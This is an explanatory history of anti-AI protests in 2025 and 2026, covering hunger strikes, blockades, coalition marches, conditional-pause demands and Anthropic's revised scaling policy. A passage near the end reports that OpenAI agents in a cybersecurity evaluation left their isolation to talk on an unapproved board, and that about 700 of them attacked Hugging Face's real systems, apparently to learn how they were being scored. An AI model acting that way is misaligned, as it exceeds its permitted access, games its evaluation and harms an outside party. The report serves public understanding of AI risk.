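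The defendants admitted blocking the doors. In early November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was talking to the basketball coach Steve Kerr. A court quashed the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. That month police also jailed Reichstadter for allegedly defying an order to stay away from OpenAI. In June 2026 a jury convicted another member, the retired computer science teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing and other misdemeanours over the February blockade. She received 14 days less time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), and began a seven-day term on 14 August. Reichstadter had already been in jail while awaiting trial, but Kaufmyn may have been the first person to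 serve a sentence for an anti-AI protest. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as probably the first person jailed for one.

The subpoena made national news, but the trial attracted much less interest at first. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to send a reporter to the press conference that Kaufmyn and about 20 supporters held before her first hearing.

### Thirty days outside Anthropic

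UnHerd reported that Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 amid internal disputes, although the group later said it had removed him. On 1 September, Reichstadter, then 45, set up a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and began a hunger strike. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes.

That day he gave the security guard in the lobby a letter asking Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a meeting. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) listed his three demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI, that it use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations, and that Amodei explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives.

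Reichstadter's complaint against Anthropic, which presents itself as an unusually safety-minded lab, depended on Amodei's having acknowledged the danger. Amodei had done so by signing the extinction statement in 2023. Reichstadter told Futurism that if Amodei would not stop, he should at least explain himself face to face.

The obvious objection to the first demand is that if Anthropic stopped alone, other labs would carry on and might be less careful. That objection doesn't apply to the other two demands. Anthropic could press for international negotiations without falling behind other labs, and Amodei could have spent an hour meeting Reichstadter. A meeting would have carried some risk for the company, since it might have encouraged other people to go on hunger strike to get one.

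Reichstadter knew roughly what to expect from the fast because he had gone 14 days without food in 2022 to make Miami-Dade's mayor declare a climate emergency. On the ninth day, he said he was "holding up okay". By the second week, he was advising a hunger striker in London by video call to take vitamins and electrolytes. He also told the striker the biblical story of Abraham, who bargained with God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people could be found there, and said, "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic."

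He had planned to continue until Amodei agreed to see him. He stopped after 30 days, at the end of September, because, he later said, his "body was beginning to shut down". Amodei had not replied, and Anthropic never publicly responded to the strike.

### Trazzi's request to Demis Hassabis

On Friday 5 September, Michaël Trazzi, aged 29, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London in support of Reichstadter. Trazzi had worked in AI for three years, mostly on safety, before turning to films and interviews. On the third day Denys Sheremet joined him from Amsterdam. Sheremet had dropped out of a master's degree in AI after deciding that the main problem was the companies' haste to build human-level systems, rather than a technical one.

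In his opening statement, which a forum user reposted in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, Trazzi called on everyone at DeepMind to do what they could to stop the race. He also asked the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

Trazzi's request was already for a conditional pause, so DeepMind would not have had to stop while its rivals kept going. The Future of Life Institute had argued in 2023 that labs would like to pause but feared their competitors, and the request took that fear into account. Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI 'catastrophe'*, that he had looked for something Hassabis "might actually do, or agree to, in the next couple of weeks". He added that many people had misread the request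 as a demand to stop immediately.

The promise is weak because it is so easy to make. A lab could make it while privately believing that some competitor, perhaps a Chinese one, would never stop. Even so, it would have put Hassabis on record and given protesters something to quote to the next lab.

In his first statement, Trazzi asked DeepMind to halt if the other companies agreed to halt. In an open letter a few days later, he asked it to halt if the others actually halted. The difference matters because under the second version, every company could make the promise and keep training while it waited for the others to stop first. The first version avoids this because every company's condition is met once they have all agreed. Trazzi didn't explain in either version how DeepMind would know that its rivals had really stopped. When his group Stop the AI Race revived the demand in 2026, it asked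 for a halt that the labs could verify.

According to Trazzi, a close colleague of Hassabis passed the letter on to him. UnHerd noted that DeepMind did not respond publicly. Several researchers from DeepMind and from Meta's nearby office stopped to talk, though many more walked past looking at the ground. Trazzi (2026) wrote in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, the announcement of a 22-minute documentary, that the strike had received internal support from DeepMind employees. He didn't say how many, and he was not a neutral source.

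A student who passed Google's building every day told Waite he had never seen anyone protest there before, although about 60 people had held PauseAI's mock trial at DeepMind ten weeks earlier. A protest that lasts one afternoon is easier to miss than two men sitting in camping chairs for days.

Trazzi was tired from the start, and by the fourth day he felt it when climbing stairs. On Thursday 11 September, his seventh day, he announced that he had fainted and was stopping on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet was still fasting that Saturday, when he spoke to Reichstadter by video. It is unclear when Sheremet stopped.

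In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused. He said he thought he would. This was close to what Trazzi had wanted him to say, but it was an interview remark, not a commitment by DeepMind. There is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted it, and Hassabis had been talking about AI risk for years.

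Mikhail Samin, a sceptic who debated the strikes with Trazzi online, thought a hunger strike could be powerful if its target had to either give in or look like a villain. He didn't think these strikes met that condition, because AI companies would not realistically meet such demands for a few outsiders. Trazzi answered that this applied mostly to Reichstadter's strike, since he himself had asked for a statement and had not tried to make Hassabis look like a villain.

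Samin was right about the immediate result, since neither company conceded anything. His criticism seems to fit Reichstadter's first demand better than Trazzi's. But Trazzi's more modest demand was also not met while he was fasting, which suggests that asking for less wasn't enough to make up for how little leverage he had.

The strikes drew far more publicity than three people would normally get, including coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News. They also encouraged imitation. Trazzi was following Reichstadter's example, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who sat with Reichstadter in San Francisco, said she might fast too. When Waite asked Trazzi whether more people might risk their bodies or freedom, he replied, "That's the goal." That goal is troubling because a hunger strike harms the strikers whether or not it persuades anybody, and some may not stop when a doctor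 tells them to.

### The lockdown of OpenAI's offices

That autumn Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko. He thought people who got too scared would "just kind of shut down", and the group began to talk about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. Kirchner apparently disliked the change and stormed out of a planning meeting in November.

Kirchner came back to ask for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner allegedly hit him several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner also told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him.

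On Friday 21 November Kirchner was due at a court hearing over the blockades, and Stop AI had advertised him as a speaker at a press conference beforehand. He did not appear, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. His bicycle and camping gear were missing from his home. Stop AI warned the police and OpenAI that he might be a danger to people who worked at AI labs, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

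Accounts still differ on how definite the threat was. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people", according to Fortune. Stop AI said his behaviour had made members worry that he might get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees, but members maintained that they knew of no specific threats, UnHerd reported. Either way, the group had good reason to report a man it had just expelled for violence, even though doing so was bound to embarrass it.

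Kirchner did not attack the offices. He was still missing in 2026, and during her livestreamed press conference Kaufmyn asked him to get in touch. Friends said he had been under great stress and feared that AI would harm his sister.

Stop AI repeated its commitment to non-violence the day after the lockdown. PauseAI also condemned Kirchner's actions. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law, and Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, called the movement "extremely peaceful". For its last public event of 2025, Stop AI held a lantern-lit vigil outside San Francisco City Hall. Members prayed for the protection of every human life, including the lives of AI company employees.

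Critics thought the movement's message was partly to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of the regulation and pause groups.

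They were speaking in April 2026, just after another man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home and to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. But he had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and he stopped posting there after someone told him it would.

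Weiss-Blatt has a point, because someone who believes that a company will probably kill everyone within a few years may well conclude that peaceful protest is too slow. Kaufmyn had said on behalf of all three defendants that extinction was a credible risk within one to three years. But an activist who sincerely believes this can hardly be expected to keep quiet about it, and two men are too few to show how often such beliefs lead to violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that peaceful organising gave frightened people "something other than violence to do". That could be true of some people even if the group's slogans had frightened others.

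In 2023, an opponent of tactics like blockades feared that they would turn engineers against safety work and make the subject look crazy. There is little evidence that the blockades had the first effect at OpenAI. The second fear seems better founded, because for a time Stop AI was best known for an incident in which OpenAI's staff sheltered from one of its founders.

### A protest against a chip-machine maker

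On Saturday 13 December, three weeks after the lockdown, PauseAI held an ordinary demonstration in Amsterdam. About 25 people came, according to PauseAI (2025). Holly Elmore had counted the same number outside Meta more than two years earlier. The protest had a new target, the Dutch company ASML, which doesn't develop AI.

ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits on the most advanced chips. AI labs need enormous numbers of those chips to train frontier models. PauseAI therefore argued in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* that ASML and the Dutch government had a unique opportunity to slow the AI race. The group pointed out that ASML already withheld some exports for national security reasons and had built remote shutdown into its machines.

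The protesters wanted the Dutch government to let ASML supply only customers that met three conditions:

- They would sign binding agreements to observe a moratorium on superintelligence.
- They would accept checks by an independent regulator.
- They would require the same of their own business customers.

The last condition is essential because ASML sells to chip manufacturers, not AI labs. A manufacturer would have to impose the moratorium on the companies that buy its chips, and those companies would have to impose it on the labs that rent their computers. In principle, this would let the Netherlands restrain labs on two continents. PauseAI said that medical research and other beneficial uses of AI could continue.

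The restrictions on exports to China were a much weaker precedent than PauseAI implied. The United States had wanted them, whereas PauseAI's demand would hit American labs and the manufacturers that supply them, so the Dutch government could expect intense pressure to give way. Even if ASML refused new orders, chipmakers could keep running the machines they already owned unless the company was prepared to switch them off.

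Still, the target made sense for a group with few members. PauseAI's 2024 proposal had relied on enforcing a treaty by tracking chips, and ASML was a point in the supply chain where one government could act alone. Neither ASML nor the Dutch government seems to have responded publicly to the protest.

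## Coalition marches in London and San Francisco, February to July 2026

About 300 people marched past technology companies' offices in London on 28 February 2026, eleven weeks after 25 people demonstrated against ASML in Amsterdam. PauseAI had mostly protested alone or with other groups that feared AI would cause human extinction, but many who joined it in London cared more about harm that AI was already doing. Marchers in San Francisco on 21 March and 11 July asked the AI labs to promise to pause if their rivals did.

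### Brussels and King's Cross

PauseAI had timed its international protest days to AI summits. In February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit, it invited volunteers from across Europe to a three-day conference in Brussels that was to end inside the European Parliament. As in London the previous June, the organisers paired the conference with a protest. They planned an hour-long demonstration in the square outside the Parliament for the afternoon of Monday 23 February, with a large black box to represent models that nobody can see into (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI wanted the EU to open negotiations for a treaty that would pause frontier development until safety research had made demonstrable progress. According to PauseAI UK, several conference attendees later met their own members of the European Parliament.

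The London march took place five days later. PauseAI advertised it as "March Against the Machines" and as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. It started at OpenAI's office and went through the streets around King's Cross to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, with speeches along the way and an assembly at the end. Lloyd Evans, who joined the march for The Spectator and disliked it, made fun of the chants and described a number 73 bus crawling behind the crowd and three lanes of traffic at a standstill near Euston Road. An ambulance with its siren on was stuck for a few minutes, a delay that could have hurt someone.

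PauseAI (2026) said the marchers wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said at Davos that he thought he would support one, so PauseAI singled out the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic's office was not on the route. PauseAI also complained that the British government had promised to prioritise AI safety but had not produced a law or even a consultation. None of the companies seems to have replied publicly.

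The press release quoted Stuart Russell, who had met PauseAI that week. He said most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10 and 50 percent if companies succeed in building a superintelligence. That is a stronger claim than the survey result Alistair Stewart cited in 2023, but it assumes the companies succeed, which would raise the estimates.

### Why Pull the Plug and PauseAI marched together

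Pull the Plug's founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They want the decisions of citizens' assemblies on AI to be legally binding. A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence on a question and agree on recommendations. Transformer pointed out that climate and economic campaigners have often called for such assemblies, with little success.

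Another organiser, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies in general. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) also names Mad Youth Organise as a partner. Global Action Plan, which coordinated protests against British data centres the same weekend, supported the march.

Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" of the old argument between people who fear extinction and people who object to present harms. She thought campaigners could talk about AI's current effects on people's lives and about "less likely but very serious scenarios" without treating them as competing concerns. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, made a similar appeal outside Google DeepMind, telling the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

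The agreement probably held because it was narrow and nobody had to accept anyone else's reasons. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because, as one of them put it, AI companies were scraping artists' work and replacing the artists. One had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could do anything catastrophic but worried about a future system turning him into a paperclip. He was referring to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence that is told to make paperclips and converts everything, including people, into them. Others talked about data centres and their water use. A musician named Andy wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI.

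The speeches were just as varied. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, compared the moment to the arrival of nuclear weapons, argued that countries could choose to cooperate, and warned about autonomous weapons. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was in the headlines that week, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. They evidently did not follow AI news closely, and PauseAI had struggled to reach such people in 2023.

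"Slow down" would give each side only part of what it wants. A pause in frontier training would not remove the image generators that already compete with illustrators. A binding citizens' assembly might decide that development should continue as long as companies paid artists properly. PauseAI could not accept that decision, though Pull the Plug presumably would have to. The assembly after the march did not test this, because its members had just marched and could hardly represent the public.

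Some marchers disliked the messages of others in the coalition. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, an attendee's account, complained of "doomer anti AGI rhetoric" and argued that calling AI a transformative technology amounted to advertising it. Some people who had come because they feared extinction complained instead that general hostility to big technology companies drowned out their warning. PauseAI's leaders had worried about this kind of dilution, but PauseAI UK still judged the coalition "a great success".

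The Extinction Rebellion volunteer's account gives some support to that judgement, because it suggests that at least one person from a partner group remembered PauseAI's demand. She attended as a mother and a creative worker, and she summed up the marchers' request as "a pause". She also wrote that the placards weren't calling for an end to everything new. She is not a reliable witness on numbers, since she estimated the crowd in the "thousands", far above every other figure.

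### The commitment Anthropic dropped

Four days before the London march, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows when its models become more dangerous. Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop The AI Race (2026), cited the change as a reason to march on the company's San Francisco headquarters, writing that Anthropic had "quietly dropped its own commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous".

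Under the old rules, Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and matched them to increasingly strict safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed this up as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", which meant the company would have to stop if the safeguards were not ready in time.

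The new version splits the safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, including keeping its existing protections. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do, including protecting models from theft by the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). In an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund agree with the marchers that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

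"Quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic (2026) published a long explanation on the same day. The explanation did not use the word "pause", however. The old commitment was also weaker than it sounded. Since the policy's second version, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund think many people still took the commitment as binding, and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

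Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic hoped, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research institute RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

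Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, those others "would set the pace" and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Governments could not easily have ignored a lab that actually paused, whereas a published report admitting to high risk probably won't have the same effect. Their first reaction was negative, but they came to think it was better for the company to be honest than to retain a commitment it would not have followed, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

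Anthropic deserves credit for its honesty, but the episode also confirms what PauseAI said when OpenAI deleted its ban on military uses: a lab can withdraw any rule it wrote for itself, and usually does so just when the rule is about to become a burden.

Anthropic did keep some limited promises to delay development. One applies if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development as needed until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. If every other lab paused, Anthropic might well meet these conditions, and its own policy could then require it to stop too, which is close to what the marchers later demanded. But "highly capable" is a very high bar, roughly a model that could automate the work of large, top research teams. Anthropic would also decide for itself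 whether the conditions applied, and the promise would lapse once it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

### From Anthropic to xAI on 21 March

The first San Francisco march began at noon on a Saturday outside Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street. After speeches there, the plan was to walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay, then west to Elon Musk's xAI, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park. Futurism put the crowd at nearly 200. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history.

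The speakers were Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which was warning of extinction from AI before any of the AI labs existed; David Krueger of Evitable, who had also spoken at PauseAI's London conference in 2025; and Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley. *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), posted two days before the march, also listed representatives of PauseAI and QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Guido Reichstadter, who had fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic the previous autumn, returned to the building.

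*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by one of the speakers, singles out Fithian's speech. Fithian had come straight from his son's birthday party, and he imagined telling his son, years later, about the grown-ups who had protested so that the boy would have a chance to grow up.

Despite the list of groups, the crowd was much narrower than London's. According to the essay, most of the marchers think AI is quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone. Many had stayed away from PauseAI's earlier protests, and the speaker wasn't sure why they came to this one. Even with the flyers and publicity, virtually everybody seemed to know somebody else who was going. The speaker compared recruiting marchers to getting people to come and see your band at a local bar.

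This is a sensible warning against reading much into the size of the crowd. Organizers can fill a march of 200 with friends of friends, but they run out of people to recruit that way fairly soon. In Dolores Park afterwards, people who had come to sit in the sun far outnumbered the marchers, and a man whose friends had taped him to a tree and covered him in cake ingredients also drew plenty of attention.

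The local television station KGO covered the march in Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026). The report gave at least as much space to the White House's newly released framework for national AI legislation as to the marchers. Trazzi told the station he wanted a pause because AI that could automate AI research and improve itself might cause human extinction. Neither KGO nor Futurism quoted a reply from any of the three companies.

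### A pause that depends on everyone else

The marchers asked Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Musk to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if every other major lab "credibly does the same". A lab that made this promise could keep selling its existing models and would not have to stop training new ones until its rivals stopped too. During his hunger strike in September 2025, Trazzi had asked Hassabis for much the same commitment.

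The promise addresses the argument Anthropic had just made, that it could not commit to stopping because others would carry on. The marchers were asking what Anthropic would do if the others stopped. A chief executive who sincerely gives competition as the reason for continuing should find that question easy to answer.

Stop the AI Race argued that the labs had already moved partway toward its demand. Besides Hassabis's remark, it cited Amodei's statement at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. It also cited OpenAI's charter as a commitment to stop competing if another lab is closer to AGI. But OpenAI promised this only for a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

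Robin Sloan, a novelist who has worked with language models for ten years, joined the July march because of this demand. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that he would have stayed at home if the message had been "AI BAD". He was impressed that a protest movement had an objective that somebody "could conceivably" meet. He also thought people would lose less from a pause than they imagine, because businesses and researchers could spend decades working out what to do with existing models. Even if the danger turned out not to be existential, he thought a pause would be a chance to show that people can still make choices about powerful technology instead of leaving them to the market.

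Sloan is right that the promise is easy to make, since a chief executive could do it in one sentence. Pausing would be harder, and the demand leaves some of the hard parts open. Like Trazzi's open letter to DeepMind, it could be read as letting every lab wait for the others to stop first. A commenter on *You should come to The AI Protest*, a post encouraging people to join the July march, preferred a version that avoids this problem, in which each lab would promise to stop once every major lab had made the same promise. If there were five such labs, the first four could sign and keep working, and all five would stop once the fifth signed. Trazzi seemed to have a similar idea in mind when he told KGO that once everyone agreed to the conditional pause, "we can enforce" it.

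It is also unclear which companies count as major labs. The more companies the condition covers, the more likely it is that one will refuse and release the others from their promise. Before the July march, Trazzi added China to the condition, which made the promise safer for an American lab to give and less likely to take effect.

Verification is the most serious difficulty with a pause, and Anthropic discussed it at length in *When AI builds itself*, an essay published on 4 June. Several labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check on the others. *When AI builds itself* argues that this would be harder than arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and the equipment has many other uses. Labs would be strongly tempted to cheat, since one that secretly carried on could take the lead. Somebody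 would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem when they agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic noted that such systems took decades to build.

The inspectors that PauseAI has proposed could probably find the data centres. They would have more trouble establishing whether the chips inside were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, which is what a rival would want to know.

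But this is a much stronger objection to relying on a pause than to promising one. Under the marchers' wording, a lab has to pause only if the other labs credibly stop, so the promise would bind nobody if a pause couldn't be checked. A chief executive who thinks verification is impossible could therefore make the promise at no risk, though it would be worth very little until someone found a way to verify a pause. The best argument for seeking the promise anyway is that labs that had publicly agreed to pause would find it awkward not to help pay for finding one.

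### What the labs had written by July

In the same June essay, Anthropic came closer to the marchers' demand than any lab had in writing. It said the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or halt it for a while, so that society and alignment research could keep up. If systems existed to verify that other leading developers had stopped or slowed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" as well. It said its new research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would work with others to help build those systems.

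Four days later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company that called for an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). One of the organisation's aims would be to enable the world to act together, including by "slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say what OpenAI itself would do, or who would decide when a slowdown was needed.

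The first goal in Altman and Pachocki's plan was an automated AI researcher. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Trazzi had told KGO he wanted to prevent exactly this. Altman and Pachocki argued that people would need such systems to make fast enough progress on alignment. A pause would delay work that could make AI safe if they are right, but if they are wrong, the labs will have handed that work to systems whose own alignment nobody knows how to check. The two sides could agree on international coordination and still disagree about whether to automate AI research.

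Trazzi thought the statements fell short because expecting to do something is not the same as committing to do it. In a later post in *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, he gave this as a reason his group was marching again. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* similarly called Anthropic's sentence a "halfhearted commitment" and suggested that the company might have had its future shareholders in mind. Sloan was more generous, saying that the sentence was weakened by a few extra clauses but still clearly conveyed the spirit of the marchers' demand.

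Those extra clauses are mostly reasonable, and the requirement for verification is hardly different from the marchers' own "credibly". It is fairer to criticize the verb, because a company that expects to pause can change its expectations without breaking its word. But Anthropic had just shown that it could also drop a commitment, so getting one might be worth less than Trazzi hoped.

The essay appeared about eleven weeks after the marchers stood outside Anthropic's office and asked for something very similar. The march may have influenced it, but the essay was about how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which would have been reason enough to write it.

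### The AI Protest on 11 July

Stop the AI Race called its second march "The AI Protest". On Saturday 11 July, a crowd that Sloan put in the "low hundreds" gathered outside OpenAI in Mission Bay and walked to Anthropic's headquarters downtown. Google replaced xAI as the third company on the route. The organisers planned speeches at all three companies, with Soares, Krueger and Fithian returning and speakers from other groups in the coalition joining them.

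Trazzi said thirteen groups were taking part and expected about 200 people. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who described about half the participants as "from our conspiracy", meaning people who worry about AI risk, and half as from "random anti-data-center-type groups". Alexander thought a march like this basically had to work that way. The coalition resembled London's more than the March one had, but the organisers kept a single demand, whereas London's speakers had asked for many different things. Sloan, at least, came to San Francisco because there was only one demand.

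*You should come to The AI Protest* was written for people in AI safety, especially lab employees. It warned them that they would meet people who cared about data centres' water use or child abuse images, or who refused to use AI at all. The march called for a conditional pause, and the post's reasons were that human labour could lose its value, power could become concentrated and AI could cause a catastrophe. The official case for marching therefore included jobs as well as extinction, which made it easier for people with ordinary worries about work to join.

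The post also tried to answer employees' objections. To those who might feel like hypocrites, it replied that they could say something nurses and artists could not, which was that they were building these systems and still wanted development to slow down. It admitted that being recognised in a photograph carried some risk, despite the protection that Californian law gives to workers' political activity. It suggested that colleagues agree to come only if enough others came too, so that no one person would be singled out. This is a small-scale version of the conditional pause, with the advantage that colleagues can see whether the others have turned up.

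The organisers promised a legal, non-violent march with a police escort throughout. This mattered more after April, when a man allegedly attacked Altman's home. Sloan found the day "goofy and polite" and wondered who had paid for the marching band. As the marchers passed the baseball stadium during a Giants game, he thought that most of the fans inside probably agreed with the protest more than with the AI companies' objectives. He may be right, since many Americans told pollsters in 2023 that they wanted regulators to prevent superintelligence.

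None of the chief executives seems to have made the promise in response to the march. Within three weeks, though, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July. Altman had said the day before that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

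## Warnings from inside the labs and a wider movement, August to December 2026

In July 2026, the month of the second San Francisco march, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade. PauseAI UK had given similar warnings for three years, mostly to small crowds. Within days of the researcher's statement, tens of thousands of people signed up to its campaign. By December a nurses' union, several climate groups and Amnesty International UK had backed protests against how companies were developing AI.

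| Date | Place | Organiser | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | Berlin | PauseAI | No figure |
| 15 September | Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | No figure |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable | About two dozen at OpenAI, no total |
| 14 November | Several cities | Stop AI | No figure |
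| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug and partners | "Hundreds" |
| 5 December | Stockholm | PauseAI Sweden | Up to 800 |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation, some of OpenAI's agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

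The protesters feared that training would produce systems that pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend, and hundreds of agents had apparently broken into an outside company for the sake of their scores. Nothing in this suggests that the agents meant to hurt anyone, but the protesters' argument never depended on malice.

In February, Bengio and colleagues had judged AI's capabilities too weak for a real loss of control. The break-in doesn't refute that judgment, since OpenAI could presumably still switch the agents off. OpenAI had also presumably told them to hack something, so it is less surprising that they did. But earlier examples of models evading oversight came mostly from laboratory tests with simulated victims, while this break-in had a real victim in Hugging Face.

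OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026).

No large street protest seems to have followed in August. The break-in probably made people more willing to believe the September warnings, which had a much more visible effect.

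### Who said 10%

Throughout the autumn, protesters quoted an estimate from Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), he said he personally believed there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. The outlet added that experts still disagreed about both the likelihood and the timing.

Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, credited Jacob Coxon with the sudden public interest. "Suddenly Jacob Coxon tells the world" that AI researchers earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, he told Foot, and "suddenly the message clicks". Foot did not explain who Coxon was, evidently expecting readers to know the name from that week's news.

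Hubinger gave his own estimate, while Coxon, in Miller's paraphrase, described what other researchers believe and gave no number. Hubinger's deadline, "within the next decade", runs to 2036, and Coxon's, "the end of the decade", is about four years away. Foot's article referred to "a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade", which appears to combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. That version is considerably more alarming than what Hubinger is reported to have said.

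A protester outside Microsoft in Brussels had carried the same number on a placard in May 2023. But in September 2026 it came from an employee of a leading lab, soon after news that agents had attacked a real company.

Hubinger's job gives his estimate some weight, because people inside a lab see models before the public does and have little to gain personally from frightening people. But the figure is one person's judgement, not an experimental result. Some people also join labs because they already worry about extinction, so researchers' fears may partly reflect who chooses to work there.

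Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026) reports that the heads of large AI companies also warned about superintelligence on the weekend of 12 and 13 September. Michaël Trazzi of Stop the AI Race noted that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both called that week for governments to intervene in the pace of frontier development. Protesters had been asking chief executives for such statements for three years, and could now tell governments that even the companies wanted them to act.

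### Downing Street and Berlin

PauseAI UK demonstrated at the gates of Downing Street, probably on Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK dated the protest to the Wednesday, but its article used a stock picture, whereas Foot spoke to Miller and his newspaper printed photographs from the gates.

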